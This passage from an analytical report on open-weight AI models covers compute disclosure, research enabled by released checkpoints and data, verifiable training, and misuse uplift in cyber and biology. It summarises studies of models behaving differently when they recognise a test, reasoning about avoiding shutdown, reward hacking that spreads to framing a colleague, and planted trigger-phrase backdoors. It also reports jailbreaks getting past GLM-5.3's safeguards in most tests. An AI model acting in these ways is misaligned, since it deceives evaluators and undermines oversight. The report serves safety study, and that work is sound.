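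Anthropic's limit is about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro's pre-training, but the real gap may be much smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the limit includes post-training, which the V4-Pro estimate excludes. In a reply, another user points out that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

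Such errors matter for regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that rules covering only models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations could miss some very capable ones. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, which is almost exactly the formula's estimate for V4-Pro. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would hurt Anthropic competitively, but considered the issue too important to keep it secret.

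Closed developers have also begun to publish other measures. Kaplan released a curve of the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models over time, after OpenAI did the same in November. The loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, not how much computation its training used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power among different uses. DeepSeek's cost figures for V3 left out this kind of information, since they covered one training run and none of the experiments. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, but the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor the figures.

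## What safety researchers can study and verify

AI safety researchers study questions such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or which training examples weakened its refusals. Open weights let them start on many of these questions, but they usually need more than the weights to find the cause of a behaviour.

| Safety question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| What information does the model hold internally, and how does it behave after further training? | Final weights |
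| What did post-training add? | Base model as well |
| When did a behaviour appear? | Checkpoints |
| Which examples caused it? | Training data, and enough of the recipe to repeat the stage |
| How did the model learn to cheat its reward? | Training environments, and a model from before that stage |

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside research that used its Olmo models. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses, and whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another team used Olmo 3 and infini-gram, Ai2's search engine for huge text collections, to study how models reason about drug names. The list also includes the study of reworded test questions. Ai2 writes that a fully open model was essential in every case. That is probably too strong for parts of this work, since anyone with a model's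 weights can change a patient's race in a prompt and compare the answers, though they would need the training data to find out what it says about such patients.

### What a model represents

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations contain information about which statements are true, and a similar probe might one day warn users when a model says something false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested truth probes on Olmo 3 with varying numbers of labelled examples. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained models than on the base models, regardless of how many examples they were trained on.

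Each of these measurements requires only the model's weights. Ai2's checkpoints also let the researchers track how the information built up during pre-training. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main stage and 0.111 in the released base model.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. Google and Alibaba had released enough of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 for researchers to compare the models before and after post-training. The researchers added OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus because those models' developers had also published the training data and a checkpoint from each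 stage of post-training.

### What post-training added

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave Olmo 3 7B the same 20 items framed as an internal safety evaluation, as real use, or with neither framing. The finished model complied with harmful requests 3.6 percentage points less often under the evaluation framing than under the real-use framing.

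Unlike the finished model, the base model complied more often in the evaluation setting, by 5.7 points, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Post-training raised refusals by 33.6 points when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, 18.6 points when it mentioned real use and 21.8 points with no context. Post-training therefore seems to have created the finished model's tendency to refuse more often in the evaluation setting, which researchers could not have established from the finished model alone.

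This was a small pilot, and the two models are hard to compare. The base model's answers averaged 433 tokens and the finished model's only 31. An apparent refusal by the base model may also just be a prediction of how the text continues.

### When a behaviour appeared

Some theorists expect capable agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Reinforcement learning might encourage this, because it trains a model to achieve an objective. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the idea on 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, the version that reasons before it answers. Each checkpoint received the same 76 tasks, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers expressed reasoning about pursuing such intermediate goals.

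After supervised fine-tuning, 25 per cent of the answers did. The share rose to 38.2 per cent after preference tuning and 46.1 per cent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final model. Comparing only the start and end of this process would not have shown the rise.

The eventual decline is better established than the peak. The rate was 34.2 per cent at the checkpoint before step 200 and 38.2 per cent at the one after, so the peak may be partly noise. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55 per cent of the answers from step 200 and 88 per cent of those from the final model. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length, so some of the change could reflect what the model wrote early in its answers rather than what it would have concluded.

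*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints to track unsafe answers to harmful requests. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on two tests.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
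| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in safety, and preference tuning then made both the Think and Instruct versions less safe. Researchers can't tell from the checkpoints whether reasoning itself makes the Think version less safe than the Instruct version, because Ai2 trained the two on different data.

### Which examples caused it

After preference tuning, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced this behavior to individual training examples.

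Goodfire ran the accepted and rejected answers in each preference example through the model as it was before preference tuning, then scored the example by

(*b* · *d*) / (|*b*| |*d*|),

where *d* is the difference between the model's average activations on the accepted and rejected answers. The vector *b* is the corresponding difference between the harmful answers the model gave after preference tuning and the refusals it gave before. The score is close to 1 if an example pushes the model in the direction of the harmful change. In many of the highest-scoring examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one declined.

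Goodfire then repeated the preference tuning with altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 examples reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on high-scoring examples reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had generated the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time.

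Goodfire's later paper, *Predictive Data Debugging*, predicted what preference tuning would teach a model before the tuning was run. It used the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, mostly with Llama models, so one developer's open data can help explain another's models. The predictions closely matched what the models learned (R² = 0.9). Some of the data taught models to accept harmful requests framed as fiction, and some encouraged them to invent web links. One group of examples rewarded stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish, a pattern researchers would be unlikely to test for. Goodfire sells these methods as part of a product, so it has a reason to stress their success, but it also reports that its fixes only partly reduced the invented links.

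In Ai2 (2026), an account of this research, Leon Bergen of Goodfire says that with Olmo "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed". His team could change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints.

Even with the training data, researchers can't trace many behaviours to a small set of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 of Ai2's examples and studied seven behaviours. For each one, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible, then trained the model again. This mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing the top 10 per cent did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained such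 wording.

Training on coding problems alone also produced many of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a general assistant character during mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. They used a small sample and a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, so a full run might give different results. Refusal was the clear exception, because removing the training examples blamed for it did weaken it. Goodfire's main result also concerns refusals, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

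Open data also let researchers repeat a training stage with different settings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines whether models can detect concepts that researchers have inserted into their activations. The researchers took the Olmo 3.1 32B checkpoint from before preference tuning and ran that stage themselves on 5,000 of Ai2's examples. At one setting, the model's detection rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. At another, the two rates were about equal, so the effect of this stage depends on settings that a developer could easily leave out of a report.

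### How a model learned to cheat

In reward hacking, a model gets its reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to do this in its own training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders couldn't check how general this was because Anthropic had released neither the weights nor the environments.

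In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two Olmo 3 and two gpt-oss models on programming contest problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the models learned about the loopholes beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers.

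When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The highest average rate in the document-only runs was 12.8 per cent across six tests, in a run of Olmo 7B. It came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in a second run of the same model. Some of the increase may be unrelated to cheating, since Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers closed the loopholes.

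Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo because Ai2 had released a model from each stage of training. They could insert the documents before post-training, as Anthropic had done, without paying for pre-training. OpenAI released only the finished version of gpt-oss, so the researchers had to insert the documents after post-training. gpt-oss failed to learn from them, and it is hard to tell whether the cause was the model or the timing of the insertion. The weaker results overall are also hard to interpret while Anthropic's environments remain private. The British team published its own environments, data and checkpoints, but not its training code, which depends on internal systems.

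### What developers report about safeguards

Most developers of popular open-weight models publish little about their safety methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to tracking models after release. It also examines the documentation of the most downloaded language model from each of ten leading developers in 2025.

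| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist harmful modification | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracking where the model and its copies come from | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests, which OpenAI described in a separate paper. Six models had data selection, but the documentation for two of them, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, describes it in no more than three sentences each. The table measures disclosure rather than safety because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it.

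Missing details in model cards slow research on safeguards. Some studies found that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data greatly reduced what a model knew about it, while OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appeared ineffective. Casper and colleagues say such results are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering. They conclude that a science of open-weight safety needs open methods and evaluations as well as open weights.

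### Four differences from open-source software

The studies of Olmo assume that Ai2 trained the models as it says, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. Some people also claim that full openness lets anyone verify a model, as they can verify open-source software, but Zingg and colleagues reject the analogy for four reasons.

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and even a faithful repeat gives different weights. Researchers therefore can't verify a model's origin the way users can often verify a program's, by rebuilding it from the published code and comparing the two files bit by bit.

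Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can fix most security flaws by changing a few lines and send out the update through established channels. Fine-tuning a model to remove a flaw is unreliable and sometimes only hides it better. Retraining from scratch is the most dependable remedy, but it is very expensive. Nobody can push a repaired version to people who run the old one offline, and it may not work for those who have modified their copy.

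The harm from a flawed model often falls on third parties. People who run vulnerable software are usually at risk themselves, so they have a reason to update it. But someone who has found a way to get weapons instructions from a model has a reason to keep the old version, and other users' updates don't protect the potential victims.

People can't read weights or training data the way they read code. Programmers write software for other people to understand and maintain, and a reviewer can connect a line of code to what it does. No one can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights, and the training data is too large to inspect closely, even with automated tools.

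A developer could publish everything and still plant a hidden behaviour, such as one that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Researchers have shown that a small number of training documents can be enough, and that the text need not state the behaviour openly. If someone found suspicious documents, the developer could plausibly say that a stranger had put them on the web. The developer could also leave those documents out of the published data. A theoretical proof shows that some hidden behaviours are undetectable even with full access to the weights.

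### Ways to prove how a model was trained

One proposed remedy, proof-of-learning, has the developer save checkpoints and other records so that a checker can repeat selected parts of the training run. Honest repetitions differ slightly, so the checker has to accept results that are close but not identical, and a dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile.

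Zero-knowledge proofs of training would let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing its data, that it followed a given training procedure. This would suit developers who can't publish their data, but the proofs require far too much computation for large models. Casper and colleagues add that existing methods mostly prove simple facts, such as whether a dataset was included, while many safety techniques are hard to express in a form that a computer can prove. They expect such proofs to be useful only in niche applications, even if the proofs come to require less computation.

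Attested training uses a chip with a protected area that measures the training code and signs the measurement with a key the manufacturer has certified. The code also records hashes (checksums) of the training data and the finished weights. Users can check the published files against these hashes, but they have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. So far researchers have demonstrated attested training only for fine-tuning and small models, though newer GPUs with similar protection may change this.

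Zingg and colleagues also suggest that a developer could publish a hash of its whole dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select the training examples and their order. A developer who wanted to plant something in the data would have to add more of it to ensure that enough was selected, which might make it easier to find. Users would still need another way to confirm that the developer trained on the selected examples.

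Verifiable training removes the differences between repeated training runs, so a checker can require an exact match. It has worked for models of about a billion parameters.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a model built for this kind of checking. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs.

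The main obstacle to reproducing training exactly was rounding, because the rounded result can change with the order in which numbers are added. Rounding also makes a served model's answers depend on the other requests in a batch. Gensyn's software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero on all hardware, because Apple's GPUs do. It computes each random number from a fixed seed and a position. The order of the training text depends only on the seed and the data, not on the number of GPUs.

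Gensyn published the full dataset, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. To check a step, an auditor loads the model's state and feeds it the same text the cluster processed. One machine works through the shares of all 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the results in the original order and updates the weights. If the hash of the new state matches the published one, the step happened as declared. An auditor can do this on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop.

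Most steps processed 4.7 million tokens. At the speed Gensyn reports for its own machines, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one such step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. An ordinary computer would take much longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to check different steps.

Such an audit needs nearly complete coverage to catch a small change. If a developer had secretly altered 10 steps and auditors replayed a random 1 per cent of the run, their chance of catching at least one altered step would be only

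1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10 per cent.

Exact repetition also slowed training. On the full cluster, RepOps was about five times slower than standard software, and computing the hashes added 6 seconds to each step, which otherwise took about 22. Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, though this reduced quality somewhat. It also trained on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used to pre-train OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for the OLMo model at the same stage.

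Donaghy and colleagues write that auditors can now detect hidden behaviour planted with undisclosed data. This is true for pre-training if enough people take part, and no earlier language model release made such detection possible. But a model trained on harmful documents in the published dataset would pass every check, and most of that dataset is web text that Gensyn took from existing collections without further filtering. The audit also doesn't cover post-training, since OPEN-1B is only a base model. And Gensyn calls RepOps proprietary, so anyone who can't inspect its code has to trust Gensyn's own software to check the model. An independent program that followed the same rules would solve this.

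### What partial checks can do

Even partial checks make dishonesty harder. The developer of a closed model can replace it without telling anyone and only has to keep its visible behaviour acceptable. If a developer publishes everything, users can keep a fixed copy, search the data, review the code and retrain small parts of the model to see whether the results are roughly right. A dishonest developer has to hide its changes from all of these checks. It also can't withdraw what it has published, so researchers with better tools may find those changes a few years later.

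Zingg and colleagues accept that openness constrains developers in this way, but doubt that it deters them much when detection is unlikely. They also worry that it gives users a false sense of security. The research on Olmo doesn't settle this. Outsiders found mislabelled preference examples and test questions that Ai2 had missed, which is good evidence that openness exposes accidents. But Ai2 wasn't trying to hide these mistakes, and someone planting a behaviour would take much more care to hide it.

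The doubts about full openness do not justify releasing only the weights. A developer that does so faces even less scrutiny, because outsiders cannot search its data or compare its checkpoints.

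## How each released part affects misuse

Misuse uplift is how much a release adds to someone's ability to cause harm. If an attacker would succeed with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> using existing tools and *p*<sub>1</sub> with the new release as well, the uplift is *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>. The result depends heavily on the baseline, *p*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose an amateur has a 1 per cent chance of completing a harmful task with a search engine, 4 per cent with the best open-weight model already available and 5 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 4 percentage points compared with the search engine but only 1 compared with the older model.

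Comparing a release with existing models is the right way to decide whether that release makes matters worse, but it can hide a steady increase in risk. If ten developers each release a model that adds 1 percentage point to an amateur's chance of success, each release looks almost harmless compared with the last, but the chance has risen by 10 points. The baseline also depends on the attacker. A state weapons programme with trained specialists may gain almost nothing from a model that would help an amateur a great deal.

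There is no settled way to measure uplift. NIST, the US standards agency, published a first draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November and is taking comments until 22 February.

### Weights

A company that serves a closed model can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. People who run a model on their own machines can also switch off any filter that came with it and remove its refusals with further training.

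The best evidence of actual harm concerns images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Thousands of modified text models have their safeguards disabled, and researchers have found some trained for malicious tasks. These numbers show demand for such models, but not how much damage users have done with them or whether those users could have done it without them.

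Individuals and small groups probably gain the most from open weights, since they could never train a comparable model. A criminal company gains privacy, because no provider sees its requests. A state with a strong AI industry can build its own models, but a state without one gets a capability that no foreign supplier can cut off.

### Government tests of hacking ability

The evidence on uplift is strongest in cybersecurity, where testers can safely check whether an attack works. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated company networks that a model had to break into without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

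The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) the same month. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. The model's successor, GLM-5.3, was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's October estimate, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British institute (AISI) returned to the question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks.

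| Open-weight model | Tester | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined index | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

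The British institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed and has since roughly held. Open models still become more capable when the gap stays constant. Claude Mythos 5 represents what closed models could do in June 2026, though it is not Anthropic's strongest model, and by November anyone could download a similar model.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached an average of step 17 in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had a deliberate route through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a threat to small, badly protected networks. On 41 known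 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

Safeguards did little to prevent misuse of these models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an attack on a software flaw step by step, with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. CAISI tested the weights as Z.ai released them, but people can also remove the refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

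Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells a competing closed model, but the finding is consistent with what the government institutes found for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

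The most realistic result comes from Epoch AI. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this by hand, so the uplift is mainly that the attacks are cheaper and more people could attempt them.

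Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the target. A browser company can use a model to find flaws in its browser, then send out fixes automatically, while a hospital with old equipment may have no fix to install.

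The lag therefore helps defenders only if they use the time to prepare. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone still has to fix each vulnerability and get the fix to users before an open-weight model can find that vulnerability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a model card and code to run them. It withheld the training data, the base models and the training code. Before the release, it tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the weights. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

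The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with other developers' open-weight models.

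The altered models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of risk in both fields. gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, and OpenAI concluded that releasing it would not substantially advance what open models could do. The test contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This was a much more useful test than asking the finished model harmful questions, because it accounted for what people can do with open weights. None of the other nine developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported testing a model after deliberate tampering.

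The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, where the company could watch for misuse and close accounts. A somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors could give an attacker more practical help. The comparison with other open models avoids this problem, but it measures only the increase from one release to the next. Both comparisons also rely on test scores, which may be a poor guide to what a person could do in a laboratory.

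Casper and colleagues' complaint that model cards omit details applies here too. OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of gpt-oss's training data, apparently with little effect, and outsiders lack the information to work out why.

A worst-case test is also limited by the training methods available at the time. In 2025, OpenAI estimated what attackers could do with gpt-oss, but the weights are still available, and anyone can apply a better method to them later.

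### What recent releases report about safety

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public. In its October announcement, Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured and said the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later, so people could download the weights before they could read that report.

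Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a closed model from the same family, which people could use only as a chat service inside Meta AI. Meta could not rule out that the model posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. With its safeguards in place, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". That rating doesn't carry over to an open model, because it depends on Meta's control of the service, and anyone who downloads an open model decides how to run it.

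The important question for Muse Spark Open is how capable the model becomes after someone trains its safeguards away, and Meta's announcement includes no results on this. Companies that build products on an open model can add their own filters to protect their customers, but nobody can force an attacker to use filters.

The *DeepSeek-V4* report has no section on safety. Its table of contents lists chapters on architecture, infrastructure, pre-training and post-training, with evaluations of Chinese writing, web search, office work and coding. DeepSeek may have run safety tests without publishing them. In the British tests, V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), but this hardly affected the results.

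*K2-Horizon* devotes about ten pages to safety, with separate evaluations of the models in conversation and as agents that use tools. Its developers also published checkpoints from before the final training stages, when a model has usually had less training to refuse harmful requests. These checkpoints probably give attackers little extra help, since they can remove refusals from the finished model too. The checkpoints also let safety researchers see how those refusals developed.

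CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results on cybersecurity or safeguards for GLM-5.2. The company was more open about GLM-5.3. Axios (2026) reports that Z.ai warned of the model's hacking ability and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Anthropic's tests suggest the controls remained weak. The two-week delay also gave others very little time to prepare.

### Training data

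Publishing a training corpus gives an individual attacker little direct help. Most of the text is already on the web, and training a capable model on trillions of tokens costs far more than downloading a finished one. A company or state with its own computing power could save months of collecting and cleaning data, but this would help it build any model, not specifically a dangerous one.

A published corpus can also help people attack the model itself. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which knowledge of the data or training pipeline made attacks more successful, though they consider open weights more helpful to attackers. For example, someone who wants to plant harmful text in a future model's training data would benefit from knowing which websites the developer collects data from. The evidence comes mainly from research rather than known incidents, and developers can use the same knowledge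 to defend their models.

The text that a developer leaves out of the training data may matter more. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. If a model never learned something, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood much more retraining on such text than models with only the usual post-training protections, and did about as well in other subjects.

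One serious weakness of the filtered models was that they could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Anyone who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore get around part of the protection, if the information is online. Filtering is most likely to stop an amateur who doesn't know what to look for. A state laboratory could supply the missing knowledge from its own experts.

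The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works poorly for attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people, and for very narrow scientific topics. They are unsure whether filtering could limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were fairly small. Larger models may learn more from a few stray documents, and it is unclear whether they need stricter filters.

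Publishing a filter that removes dangerous documents from training data lets other developers use it and lets researchers find out what it misses and what it removes by mistake. But someone could also run the filter over a web archive, keep everything it rejects and use those documents to retrain a model whose original training data was filtered.

How much a published filter would help an attacker again depends on what the attacker could already do. The documents are public, and an expert could find many of them without a filter, so a state would gain little. An amateur could gain more, because the filter would pick out the documents an expert would consider important. A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the error rates and the amount of text removed, and to share the exact search terms and the trained classifier only with other developers and vetted researchers. This would address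 most of Casper and colleagues' complaint about missing details without giving everyone a tool for finding the worst material.

### Serving and efficiency

Better serving software makes each attempt at an attack cheaper, though it doesn't give a model new abilities. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on one of the British institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4-Pro's 28 cents. DeepSeek's published efficiency methods help explain its low prices, although a company can also choose to charge less.

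Cheap attempts matter because an attacker may need only one success. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders or have a cause that also defeats the next one. V4-Pro was also less capable than Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, and more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

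Efficient software also lets attackers with suitable hardware run large models themselves, without a hosting company that could monitor and ban them. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small criminal group could afford that, though it is expensive for a hobbyist.

Companies with many users, including those that defend networks, gain the most from efficiency methods, because their savings grow with every request. The prices are well documented, but nobody has measured how many additional attacks they lead to.

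### Whether withholding recipes buys safety

Developers could argue that they keep recipes private so that others can't build dangerous models. GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a recipe can matter a great deal. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, of about 700 billion parameters, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

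Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. During those two months, anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried to train it as Z.ai did. An attacker with Z.ai's practice tasks and settings would have been much more likely to succeed, so withholding them could have delayed misuse.

The usual reply is that others soon rediscover whatever a developer withholds. Much of Z.ai's recipe was already public. SiliconANGLE reports that the company built its training system on two open-source tools, slime and SAO. ByteDance and Tsinghua surpassed DeepSeek's published result on Qwen2.5-32B within two months of the R1 paper, even though the paper left out important settings. But they had to find their own improvements, which took skilled researchers and a lot of computation.

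The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long secrecy lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold both their weights and their recipes, yet open-weight developers have matched their models' hacking ability within about four to seven months. Secrecy accounts for only part of this delay, because the open-weight developers also need chips, data and time to train. Some of them may have shortened the delay by training on the closed models' answers. Withholding a recipe alone is therefore unlikely to hold back a well-funded company or a state for more than a few months.

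Publishing the recipe for a frontier model gives a small group little, because the group can't afford to run it. But the group could use a cheap recipe for making an existing model better at attacks, and might never develop one itself. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for specific components, such as environments for training models to hack or datasets of dangerous biology, and much weaker for learning rates, data mixtures and general training code.

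The safety argument for withholding the recipe is even weaker once the weights are public. An attacker who wants GLM-5.3's hacking ability can download it without knowing how Z.ai produced it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model but withholds the recipe on safety grounds, most attackers can get the part that helps them most, while safety researchers lack what they need to find out where the ability came from.

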